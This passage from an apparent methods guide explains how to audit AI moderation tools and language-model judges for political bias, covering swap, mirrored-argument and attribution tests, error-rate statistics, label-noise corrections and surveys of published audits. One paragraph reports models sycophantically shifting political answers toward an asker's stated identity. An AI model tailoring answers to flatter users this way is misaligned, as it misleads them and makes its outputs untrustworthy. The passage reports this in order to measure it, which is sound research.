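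Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and judged that 32 of them reward ignoring group differences. They then wrote their own test, with eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer depends on the group, and in the other half it doesn't. For instance, under US law, a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but has to accommodate a hijab. Moderation auditors could copy this by including pairs like the two donkey jokes, which a judge would get wrong if it ignored party names.

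Another precaution is to analyse acceptable and violating texts separately. Garg and colleagues concentrated on acceptable texts because they expected fewer asymmetric pairs among them. An insult that relies on a stereotype may become harmless when aimed at another group, but a harmless remark usually stays harmless. Their focus is sensible for studying false positives, but an audit that covered only acceptable texts would miss uneven protection from abuse.

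Passing a swap test doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Suppose people who insult Republican voters usually call them rats, and people who insult Democratic voters usually call them sheep. A judge that recognised "rats" as an insult but not "sheep" would treat the two versions of every swapped post alike, but would still miss most of the abuse aimed at Democrats.

### A swap test with 1,319 politicians

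In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) ran a swap test on a much larger scale. They put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences, drawn mainly from European news, and asked seven language models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person named. They ran the test in six languages and collected nearly 25 million answers.

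The researchers rejected sentences that would become false or odd with another name, such as one that called Christine Lagarde the director of the IMF and one that used "Merkozy", a nickname for Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy. They also wrote a male and a female version of each sentence. They still accepted some doubtful sentences, including one about somebody recommending closer ties between Mussolini and Hitler, which becomes absurd when a living politician replaces Mussolini.

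For each sentence, the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels, which measures how much the labels varied from name to name. Entropy is zero if a model gives every name the same label. Every combination of model and language showed some inconsistency. The researchers then averaged the labels by political alignment to find the direction of the inconsistency. Labels were more positive for politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative for those of the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and larger models generally had stronger biases.

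As a control, Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a name to match each politician's gender, birth year and country. With the invented names, most of the difference between political alignments disappeared. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to who the politicians were. Some of the remaining difference probably came from gender, because the models rated female names slightly higher and 90% of the far-right politicians were men.

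A model can react to a politician without reacting to that politician's side. Adolf Hitler had one of the lowest scores, 0.81 below average, but a model that rates a sentence as more negative because it names Hitler has not shown a bias against ordinary conservatives. The study also tested only sentiment labels, not moderation, so its results don't show which side a moderator would harm. If a moderator rates posts about right-wing politicians as more hostile than they are, it may wrongly remove criticism of them, which would mainly harm their opponents.

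### Mirrored arguments

Opposed sides seldom make the same argument with only a name changed. Even simple statements can need more than one word changed, as in Garg and colleagues' example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple." A test can allow for this by using mirrored arguments, which make each side's case in its own terms.

Under the invented rule, one post might read "Republican voters would bankrupt the sick to save a billionaire some tax". Its mirror could be "Democratic voters would free a burglar to feel good about themselves". Both are harsh but acceptable, because neither mentions an animal. To make a pair that breaks the rule, the auditors could add "They are sheep" to each post. If the judge repeatedly removed one side's acceptable posts and left the other's up, it would be treating that side's usual complaints more harshly.

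The weakness of this method is that the auditors have to make the posts equally strong. As in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, they can ask people from both sides to rate the posts, then discard pairs with unequal ratings before testing the judge.

Auditors can also start from an existing collection such as TwinViews-13k, which pairs left-leaning and right-leaning claims on the same topic. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), a study of systems that search for documents before answering, uses this collection. Auditors would still need to check that the paired claims are equally strong, since a shared topic doesn't guarantee it. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used a very small version of the design to test its graders, with one left-leaning answer, one right-leaning answer and a balanced one. The balanced answer gives auditors something to compare both sides with.

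Mirrored arguments suit questions of value better than questions of fact. If the evidence strongly favours one side, as it does on whether vaccines cause autism, an equally strong case for the other side would have to include false evidence. A grader checking accuracy should then mark the two cases differently.

### Labelled natural samples

Real users write posts that auditors would not think of. "Baa. Polls open at seven, red team" calls Republican voters sheep without using either word. A labelled natural sample can include such posts, and it is the only one of the four designs that measures error rates on the posts a judge receives.

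*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services using labelled samples. For each group that the texts targeted or discussed, the samples had equal numbers of hateful and acceptable texts. Balancing a sample this way does not change the two error rates, but it does change overall accuracy and the share of flags that are correct.

Hartmann and colleagues say the comparison assumes that the labels are right and that no group has more borderline texts than another. If posts about Republicans were more often sarcastic, a judge could make more errors on them even if it favored neither side. They therefore added a swap test, but used only neutral sentences because they considered hateful pairs too hard to construct.

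Sorting real posts by side introduces further errors. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, people sorting political documents into left, centre and right agreed only 64.0% of the time. Auditors should report results separately for posts whose side is unclear, since dropping those posts could hide a gap in error rates between the sides.

A fair test also needs posts collected before moderation. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) analysed 1,854,320 comments that were still visible when its researchers collected them, about a month after the period they studied. Researchers can use such a collection to study what a judge let through, but not to identify what it wrongly removed.

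Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, took two snapshots of 84,068 YouTube comments, five months apart in 2018, and treated those that had disappeared as moderated. Comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear, but they also contained more swear words, and the videos had more dislikes. The researchers combined such features into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a comment with those features belongs to a video of a given side. Among comments with similar scores, they found no significant difference between left and right in how often comments disappeared.

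This is a useful way to allow for differences in behaviour, but it doesn't measure error rates, because nobody labelled which comments broke YouTube's rules. The study also sorted comments by the video's side, not the commenter's, and many people comment on their opponents' videos. Matching can also hide unfair treatment. A heavily disliked video may attract more reports from users, so if one side organised mass reporting, matching on dislikes would make the resulting removals look justified.

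### Why each side needs acceptable and violating texts

A test set that contains only violations can reveal false negatives but not false positives, because it has nothing a judge could wrongly remove. One of the collections that Hartmann and colleagues used had 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 hateful and 200 acceptable, and Google's moderation service flagged 385 of them. It must have caught at least 185 of the hateful texts, so an audit using only those 200 would have rated its protection as excellent. But it must also have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the acceptable texts.

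The same applies to swap tests and mirrored arguments. Suppose a judge removes any post that contains both "Republican" and "rats", but correctly applies the rule against abuse to posts about Democrats. It would remove both "Republican voters are rats" and "Democratic voters are rats". Auditors would find the gap only if they added acceptable posts, such as "Stop calling Republican voters rats" and its Democratic counterpart. A test with only acceptable posts couldn't show whether the judge misses abuse.

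### Attribution tests

In an attribution test, the auditors could submit "My neighbours vote like sheep" three times, attributed first to a Republican, then to a Democrat, then to no one. The verdict should be the same each time, because the rule makes no exception for either party's members.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, used this design with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Four language models rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author. The others attributed the statement to "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models in the study. The "a person" condition separates the effect of a nationality from the effect of mentioning any author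 at all.

An attribution test keeps a post's words the same and changes only the stated author, so a different verdict is harder to justify than in a swap test. It can still be justified when the author changes what the words mean. "The rats are voting today" may be a joke about an opponent's insult if a Republican writes it, but it is an insult if a Democrat does. The test is also irrelevant to a judge that never sees who wrote a post.

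The judge may also react to the auditor's identity. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six language models on political questionnaires, changing only how the asker described themselves. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Moderation verdicts may shift less than questionnaire answers, but auditors can easily avoid the problem by using the platform's own instructions and leaving out any hint of who is asking.

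### Testing a pipeline in stages

A verdict is often the last of several steps, and a difference between sides can arise in an earlier one. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited 790 logged decisions by a rebuilt version of MTikGuard, a published system for moderating TikTok videos. The system extracts a clip's speech and on-screen text and cuts the text to a fixed length. One branch of the classifier processes this text, another processes the video frames, and the system combines their outputs to decide whether the clip is safe. The sides were languages, with 482 clips in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 in a language the software couldn't identify.

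| Stage | Criterion for a finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A statistically significant difference in how much text reaches the classifier | Met: the median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, the median English clip 76.2% |
| Classifier | One branch carries information about the language, and removing that branch's input closes the gap without disabling the classifier | Half met: the text branch carried the information, but removing speech or on-screen text left the gap unchanged |
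| Decision | A gap in error rates of at least 5 percentage points that is also statistically significant | Not met: the largest gap was 7.97 points, but it was not significant |

Every clip had the same length limit of 64 word pieces, the fragments into which a language model divides text. Subasi and Chudziak attribute the difference at the input to Vietnamese needing 6.9% more pieces per character, but that seems too little to explain the whole difference. The Vietnamese clips probably also contained somewhat more text, although the researchers found no significant difference in length.

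The finding at the classifier stage is weaker evidence of unfairness. Any system that reads both Vietnamese and English will represent them differently, but this difference need not affect its verdicts. Removing the video closed the gap, but only because the system then flagged every clip.

The largest gap at the decision stage was between clips in an unidentified language, where the system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe clips, and English clips, where it wrongly flagged 4 of 46. With so few clips, the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap that large, so the result doesn't show that the system was fair. The difference at the input, however, was between Vietnamese and English, whose false-positive rates were close, at 9.9% and 8.7%. The researchers did not retrain the system with a longer limit, so nobody knows whether the lost text changed any verdicts.

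Checking the input is still worthwhile, because a length limit can change what a post appears to mean. A judge applying the invented rule might receive only "Republican voters are rats", without the next sentence, "The senator who said that should apologise."

### An audit procedure

Auditors could combine these designs in the following order.

1. Write down the rule, the two sides, and whether "side" means the speaker's or the target's. Decide how large a gap would count as a finding before seeing any verdicts.
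2. Collect real posts from before moderation, and sort them by side. Keep unclear cases as a separate group.
3. Label the posts without looking at the judge's verdicts, using more than one standard if the sides dispute the labels. Draw enough acceptable and violating posts for each side.
4. Write swap pairs of both kinds. Ask people from both sides which pairs deserve different verdicts, and analyse those separately.
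5. Add controls that change only the wording, and others that name fictional groups.
6. Write mirrored arguments and have people from both sides check that they are equally strong. If the judge normally sees who wrote a post, add an attribution test.
7. Run the judge with the platform's own instructions, threshold and length limit, and without any sign of the auditors' politics. Repeat some texts to see how often the verdict changes by itself.
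8. Calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates separately for each side. In the swap test, count changes in each direction and compare them with the controls. Report refusals separately.
9. Compare the designs. If a gap in the natural sample is absent from the swap test, look for differences in how the sides write or in how difficult their posts are. If names alone change the verdict, check whether truth, history or meaning could justify it.
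10. Examine the earlier stages of the pipeline, whether or not the verdicts show a gap. If less of one side's text reaches the judge, restore the missing text and run the test again.
11. Publish the number of texts behind every rate, along with the results that showed no gap.

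## How are the two sides' error rates estimated and compared?

Even a judge that treats both sides alike will rarely have exactly the same error rate on two samples of posts. Before auditors report a side gap, they have to work out how large a difference chance could produce, and whether mistakes in their own labels could have created or hidden a gap.

### The gap and its interval

The side gap is side A's error rate minus side B's, with acceptable texts as the denominator for false positives and violating texts for false negatives. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 50 of 500 acceptable posts from side A and 25 of 500 from side B. The false-positive rates are 10% and 5%, so the gap is 5 percentage points. Another 1,000 posts would give a slightly different figure, and a 95% confidence interval shows how different it might be:

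gap ± 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/m + b(1 − b)/n]

Here a and b are the two sides' error rates, and m and n are the numbers of texts used to estimate them. The interval runs from 1.7 to 8.3 points and excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 posts per side and the same percentages, the interval would run from −2.3 to 12.3 points, which is compatible with no gap. The same formula gives the interval for false negatives, using violating texts instead of acceptable ones.

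Subasi and Chudziak's TikTok audit had only 12 safe clips on one side, and this formula gives an interval of about −15 to +31 points for its largest gap.

The formula breaks down when errors are very rare. If a judge made no mistakes on 20 posts from each side, the interval would have zero width, although 20 posts can't rule out an error rate of 5%. Before calculating intervals for language-model judges, Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong verdict to each group of human-labelled texts. Doing the same here gives an interval of about 12 percentage points either side of zero. The formula also assumes that the posts are independent, and 500 posts from 20 busy accounts hold less information than 500 from different accounts. Auditors can allow for this with a bootstrap. They draw whole accounts at random, with replacement, recalculate the gap, repeat this thousands of times, and take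 the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With enough texts, the interval around even a trivial gap will exclude zero, so auditors also need to decide how large a gap matters. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested whether AI judges react to irrelevant cues. They called a reaction a bias only if its whole interval lay above 5 percentage points, and unclear if the interval contained 5. By that rule, the gap with an interval of 1.7 to 8.3 points is unclear, though statistically significant.

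### How many texts an audit needs

Auditors can calculate the sample size in advance if they choose the gap they want to detect. Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007), in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, work through an example with the same percentages as the one above. They want to know how many patients a trial needs to tell a 5% rate of repeat surgery from a 10% rate. The formula is:

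n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

Here p is the average of a and b. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four in five such studies would detect the difference if it existed. The result is 433 patients per group, so an audit would need about 430 acceptable texts per side. For 90% power, *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, gives 1.28 in place of 0.84, which raises the requirement to about 580 per side.

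| True false-positive rates | Acceptable texts per side, for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 75 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 |

Detecting a 2.5-point gap between the two sides' error rates takes more than three times as many texts as detecting a 5-point gap. A 5-point gap is also harder to detect when both rates are higher, because the rates then vary more from sample to sample.

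Comparing false negatives takes just as many violating texts, which may be harder to find. If 10% of a side's posts break the rules, auditors would have to label about 4,300 posts to find 430 violations. They can't reduce this work by checking only flagged posts, since those contain no false negatives.

### Paired tests for swapped texts

A swap test needs a different calculation because the two versions of each post are nearly identical. Suppose auditors write 500 acceptable posts in which the author mentions voting for side A, then make a copy of each that changes only the side. The judge flags both versions of 60 posts, neither version of 400, only the side A version of 28, and only the side B version of 12.

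The 460 pairs with matching verdicts show no difference in treatment, so the McNemar test uses only the 40 split pairs. If the judge were indifferent to side, each split would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the count is from an even division:

z = (28 − 12) ÷ √(28 + 12) = 2.53

If the judge treated both sides alike, a division at least this uneven would occur about 1.1% of the time (p = 0.011). The gap is 16 posts in 500, or 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.7. If the auditors had wrongly treated the versions as separate samples, with 88 of 500 flagged against 72 of 500, the interval would have run from −1.3 to 7.7. Because that range includes zero, they would have missed the gap. Pairing narrows the interval by removing the variation that comes from some posts being harder to judge than others.

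For small samples, textbooks often recommend an exact version of the test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. For 28 against 12, it gives p = 0.017. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it misses too many real differences. They prefer the plain test or a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.012 here. In 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference, the mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The plain test's rate was above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%.

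The choice between the mid-p and exact tests matters most when few pairs have differing outcomes. In one medical study that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, seven of 21 children developed an airway problem after a transplant and one other child recovered from it. The mid-p test gives p = 0.039, and the exact test gives p = 0.070.

### Shifted scores and poor separation

A gap between the sides can arise because the judge scores all of one side's posts too high, or because it is worse at telling that side's violations from its acceptable posts. The two error rates show which has happened.

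Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the judge flags everything above 50. In the table, each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The last two columns show alternative versions of side A.

| | Side B | Side A, scores shifted up | Side A, poor separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of acceptable posts | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Average score of violating posts | 70 | 80 | 60 |
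| False positives, threshold 50 | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| False negatives, threshold 50 | 9% | 2% | 25% |
| False positives, threshold 60 | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| False negatives, threshold 60 | 25% | 9% | 50% |

When the scores are shifted, side A has more false positives than side B but fewer false negatives. Setting the threshold at 60 for side A and 50 for side B would equalize both error rates across the sides, but using different thresholds raises objections. A shared threshold can't equalize them, because raising it to 60 for both sides would miss a quarter of side B's violations. If the shift were small and the scores of acceptable and violating posts barely overlapped, a shared threshold set between the two groups of scores could still work.

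When the judge separates violations from acceptable content poorly on side A, it makes more errors of both kinds there. Raising side A's threshold to 60 cuts false positives to 9% but lets through half the violations. No threshold would make the judge as accurate on side A as on side B, so the judge itself has to improve.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these cases without choosing a threshold. It uses the AUC, the probability that a random violating text scores higher than a random acceptable one. The AUC within side B is 0.97. Within side A, it is also 0.97 if the scores are shifted, but 0.83 if they separate violating from acceptable texts poorly. The paper also compares one group's texts with everyone else's. A side will probably get false positives if its acceptable texts often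 outscore everyone else's violations, and the judge will probably miss that side's violations if they often score below everyone else's acceptable texts.

Borkan and colleagues tested two early versions of Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, on simple sentences written from templates. The first version separated toxic from harmless sentences containing "homosexual" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. But toxic sentences without the word scored higher than harmless ones with it only 43% of the time. A later version, trained on extra harmless examples, raised that figure to 91%.

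For real short comments about gay people, the first version's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could have separated them. Someone who audited it with only the templates would have mistaken this poor separation for a shift in scores.

### Errors in the reference labels

All these calculations treat the reference labels as correct, so labellers who lean against one side can distort them.

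Labellers who are harsher on one side can make a fair judge look lenient towards that side. Suppose a judge has a true false-positive rate of 5% and a true false-negative rate of 20% on both sides. Each side has 1,000 posts, 200 of them violations. The labellers make no mistakes on side B. On side A they recognise every violation but also label 80 of the 800 acceptable posts as violations. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, it flags 4 of those 80 and passes 76. Auditors using these labels count 280 violations on side A, of which the judge seems to have missed 116 (40 real violations and 76 mislabelled posts). Its false-negative rate therefore appears to be 41% on side A and 20% on side B.

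If auditors know the labellers' error rates for each side, they can undo this. A more careful panel could estimate those rates by relabelling a sample. Let u be the share of acceptable texts that the labellers wrongly call violations, and v the share of violations they miss. Then:

share of violations caught = [F(1 − u) − F₀] ÷ [L − uN]

share of acceptable texts passed = [P(1 − v) − P₁] ÷ [N(1 − v) − L]

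N is the number of texts, and L is the number labelled as violations. F is the number of texts the judge flagged, and F₀ is the number of those labelled acceptable. P is the number of texts it passed, and P₁ is the number of those labelled as violations. For side A, u is 0.1 and v is zero. The judge therefore caught 80% of violations ((200 × 0.9 − 36) ÷ (280 − 100)) and passed 95% of acceptable texts ((800 − 116) ÷ (1,000 − 280)). These are its true rates.

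These formulas come from medicine, where doctors often have to check a new test against an imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that the formulas recovered the true rates even when the reference was less accurate than the new test. In one clinical dataset, a test for abnormal cells appeared to catch 65% of cases, but the estimate rose to 89% after correction for errors in the biopsies used as the reference.

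The formulas require the judge and the labellers to err independently, which is doubtful on contested questions. A judge trained on human labels may share the labellers' lean. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 80 of side A's acceptable posts, a false-positive rate of 10%, which is twice its rate on side B. If the labellers also got half of those 80 posts wrong, the corrected rate for side A is 5.6%, which almost hides the 5-point gap between the sides. If the labellers got all 80 wrong, the formula would put the share of violations the judge caught at 120%.

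An impossible figure like that should alert auditors, but it doesn't prove the errors are shared. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also obtained such figures with independent errors when the base rate was below 10% or above 90%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also assumes independent errors when correcting language-model judges for human error, and adds that uncertainty about the human labels carries over into the corrected rates.

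When nobody knows the labellers' error rates, auditors can calculate how many wrong labels would overturn their finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives the limits for labellers who miss some violations. Suppose the judge flags 80 of the 800 side A posts labelled acceptable, a false-positive rate of 10%, and its rate on side B is 5%. If k of the 800 were really violations, side A's true false-positive rate lies between (80 − k) ÷ (800 − k) and 80 ÷ (800 − k). The lower limit applies if the judge flagged all k. With 43 missed violations, that limit falls just below 5%, so mistakes in about 4% of side A's 1,000 labels could reverse the gap.

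Accounting for label errors doesn't always shrink a gap, however. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed the COMPAS data, assuming that enough white reoffenders had escaped arrest to make both races' true reoffending rates equal. In most of the scenarios they considered, the racial differences in error rates were larger than measured. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduced their limits and warned that such an analysis gives false reassurance if its assumptions are unrealistic.

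Biased labels can also mislead a developer who tries to close a gap. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which a quarter of one group's labels are wrong. A classifier adjusted to equalise the groups appears to detect half the positive cases in each, but it actually detects two-thirds in the group with the faulty labels and half in the other.

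Auditors can also run the calculation the other way, using a judge's flags to estimate how often each side breaks the rules. With a formula that Lee and colleagues recommend, adapted to moderation, the base rate is:

(share of texts flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of side B's posts. If its false-positive rate is 5% and its false-negative rate is 20%, then 20% of the posts are violations. But if its false-positive rate on side B is really 10%, only about 14% are. Using the 5% rate for both sides would count some of the judge's mistakes as side B's violations. Auditors therefore need human-labelled texts from each side. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled texts.

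### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Lukassen and colleagues tested 15 judges, seven of them language models and eight of them typed decision models. Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Each judge compared pairs of answers, then saw the pairs again with an irrelevant cue added, such as a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. Each judge also saw every original pair twice, so that the researchers could correct for verdicts that change by chance when the text stays the same.

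The researchers took the share of verdicts that changed with the cue, subtracted the share that changed on the rerun, and called the result the excess. In the swap test above, 40 of 500 pairs had different verdicts. If 20 of 500 verdicts changed when the auditors resubmitted the same text, the excess would be 20 in 500, or 4 percentage points.

The excess of changes with a cue over changes on a rerun can understate the cue's effect. Suppose a cue would change 20 of 100 verdicts, and chance alone would change 10. If they act independently, chance will reverse about 2 of the cue's 20 changes and alter 8 of the other 80 verdicts. Auditors would see 26 changes with the cue and 10 on a rerun, an excess of 16 instead of 20. Dividing 0.16 by 1 − 2 × 0.10 restores the 0.20. Lukassen and colleagues chose not to make this correction because chance and the cue probably both act on close calls and so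 aren't independent.

The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight of 11 tests before the correction but in only three after it, because most decision models hardly ever changed a verdict by chance.

Subtracting reruns still doesn't isolate the effect of a cue's meaning. Notes giving an assistant an identity such as "Black" or "Muslim" had a median excess of 3 points, while a note calling it a software engineer had an excess of 4, so the judges were apparently reacting to the presence of a note. The excess also doesn't show direction, so auditors looking for a gap between sides still need the 28-to-12 split. Chance should add about equally to both numbers, which makes a gap harder to detect but doesn't create one.

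### Testing many groups

An audit may cover dozens of parties, nations or religions. If auditors test 20 groups for a gap and none exists, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. Testing both error rates for each group raises that chance to 87%.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Lukassen and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings. Auditors rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests. They then treat the largest p-value that falls within its limit, and every smaller one, as significant.

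Suppose tests on ten groups give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.041, and five more above 0.05. Without a correction, auditors would report five gaps. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, they would report four, because the limits for the five smallest values are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. With Bonferroni's limit of 0.005, they would report one. Auditors looking for possible problems to study further may prefer Benjamini–Hochberg, while a regulator about to fine a platform may want the stricter rule.

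Lukassen and colleagues applied the procedure to their p-values but not to their rule that the whole interval must lie above 5 points. With 12 tests on each of 15 judges, a few of the biases they report could be due to chance.

### How many labelled essays reveal a grader's bias

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) estimated how many human-marked essays are needed to show that a grader is too harsh or too lenient. They had five open language models mark essays from three collections and subtracted the human score from each model's score. Starting with five essays and adding five at a time, they calculated a bootstrap interval for the average difference and stopped when it excluded zero. They did this for 200 combinations of model, marking criterion, prompt and part of the data.

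| Collection | Combinations | Median essays needed | 90th percentile | Maximum | Bias never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (one overall score) | 20 | 10 | 176 | 1,460 | 0 |
| ELLIPSE (six criteria) | 120 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0 |
| DREsS (three criteria) | 60 | 5 | 176 | 650 | 2 |

The number of essays needed to detect a bias depends mostly on the size of the bias. Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar in ELLIPSE about one point too low on a five-point scale, and five essays were enough to detect this. On ASAP 2.0, with full marking guidelines, the same model was only 0.05 points too low on average, and detecting that took 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other.

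The smallest figures are too optimistic for planning. Stopping at the first interval that excludes zero is a form of multiple testing, because each added batch is another chance for the interval to exclude zero by luck. A bootstrap from five essays also tends to produce an interval that is too narrow. Auditors should fix the number of essays in advance or use a method that allows for repeated checks.

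More importantly, the study measured overall strictness, which is easier to detect than a gap between sides. A side gap is the difference between two averages, each with its own uncertainty, so detecting one takes about four times as many essays in all as detecting an overall bias of the same size. Bhandari and colleagues give a formula for comparing two averages, n = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where n is the number of essays per side, d is the difference and s is the standard deviation. If the differences between a grader's scores and the human ones have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, detecting a side gap of 0.1 points takes about 1,000 essays per side, or 2,000 in all. With the same standard deviation, five essays might be enough to detect that a grader is a full point too harsh on everyone.

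## Do moderation tools protect some groups better than others?

Researchers test whether a moderation tool protects groups equally by comparing its scores or verdicts on texts about different groups. They have done this much more for race, religion and sexual orientation than for political parties.

### OpenAI's filter in January 2023

*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) was an early test of whether the filter that OpenAI ran alongside ChatGPT treated political sides differently. It was published by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that promotes economic choice and individual responsibility. Rozado combined 356 unflattering adjectives with 19 sentence templates and tested the resulting 6,764 insults on each group. The filter was more likely to label the same insult hateful when it was about Democrats rather than Republicans, or liberals rather than conservatives. Rozado got similar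 results with other templates and with lists of between 26 and 820 adjectives, so the choice of insults probably doesn't explain the difference.

One chart in the brief ranks 78 group names by the filter's average hate score. In all six left–right pairs, such as "leftists" and "rightists", the left-wing name ranked higher. "Republicans" came second to last, above only "wealthy people". But the wording of a name also mattered, since "right-wing people" ranked above both "leftists" and "Democrats". All twelve political names ranked in the lower half, so the filter protected both sides less than it protected most ethnic and religious groups.

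The party effect was also fairly small. The choice among four party names explained 2.4% of the variation in the insults' scores, compared with 7.8% for the choice between women and men. Most of the remaining variation presumably came from the adjectives and templates.

Rozado had no reference labels, so the test shows that the filter was inconsistent but not which verdicts were errors. Many definitions of hate speech cover only characteristics such as race, religion and sex. Under such a definition, insults to either party are acceptable, and the filter produced extra false positives among posts that criticised Democrats. If the rule also protects political groups, the filter instead produced extra false negatives among attacks on Republicans. Either way, the right is at a disadvantage, assuming that most people who insult Democrats are on the right.

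### The parties in later tests

OpenAI has since replaced that filter, and later tests repeat only parts of Rozado's comparison. The closest test, in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, varied the speaker's party instead of the target's. Three language models rated the same 5,000 harmless comments from news sites, so any flag was a false positive. An opening phrase attributed each comment to a Democrat, a Republican or "someone".

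| Comments wrongly flagged, of 5,000 | "Someone" | "A Democrat" | "A Republican" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49 | 68 | 107 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 278 | 287 | 331 |

All three models made more mistakes when the supposed author was a Republican than a Democrat. This comparison is cleaner than comparing either party with "someone", because the openings for the two parties differed only in the party's name, while the one for "someone" also left out the word "politics". For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap between the parties is 0.8 percentage points, with an interval of 0.3 to 1.3 points even under the formula for separate samples, which is too cautious here because the comments were identical. For the other two models, that formula gives intervals that include zero. A paired test might find a difference, but the paper reports paired tests only between each party and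 "someone".

The researchers also asked the models to imagine the most likely writer and situation behind the comments they had wrongly flagged. The imagined scenes tended to evoke Republicans more strongly than Democrats, which fits the pattern in the table. Together with Rozado's result, this suggests that some OpenAI models from around 2023 treated people on the right slightly worse, both as speakers and as targets. But the two tests used different models and different kinds of text, and none of these models is current.

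### The same insult in seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran a much larger swap test in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, an insult and, in most cases, a call to action. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences. They also wrote 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones, such as "All [group] are human beings".

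They sent the sentences to seven systems. Two were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and the last was Google's Perspective. The researchers put all the systems' scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

The systems disagreed widely about the same sentences. Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94, while Perspective gave them 0.51. Besides differing in strictness, the systems ranked the groups differently. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. The prompts can't explain much of this disagreement, because each language model gave nearly the same verdicts under ten different sets of instructions.

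Across the seven systems, insults about sexual orientation averaged 0.82, race 0.79, gender 0.77 and religion 0.74. Insults about ideology averaged 0.56. So these systems, like OpenAI's 2023 filter, generally protected political groups less than groups that anti-discrimination rules usually cover.

The 125 groups included Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives, but Fasching and Lelkes don't discuss how the two sides compare. Their results therefore don't settle whether the gap Rozado found remains in OpenAI's newer service. Their figures for "woke people" and Christians are the closest they come to a political contrast.

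| Average score for hateful sentences about | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

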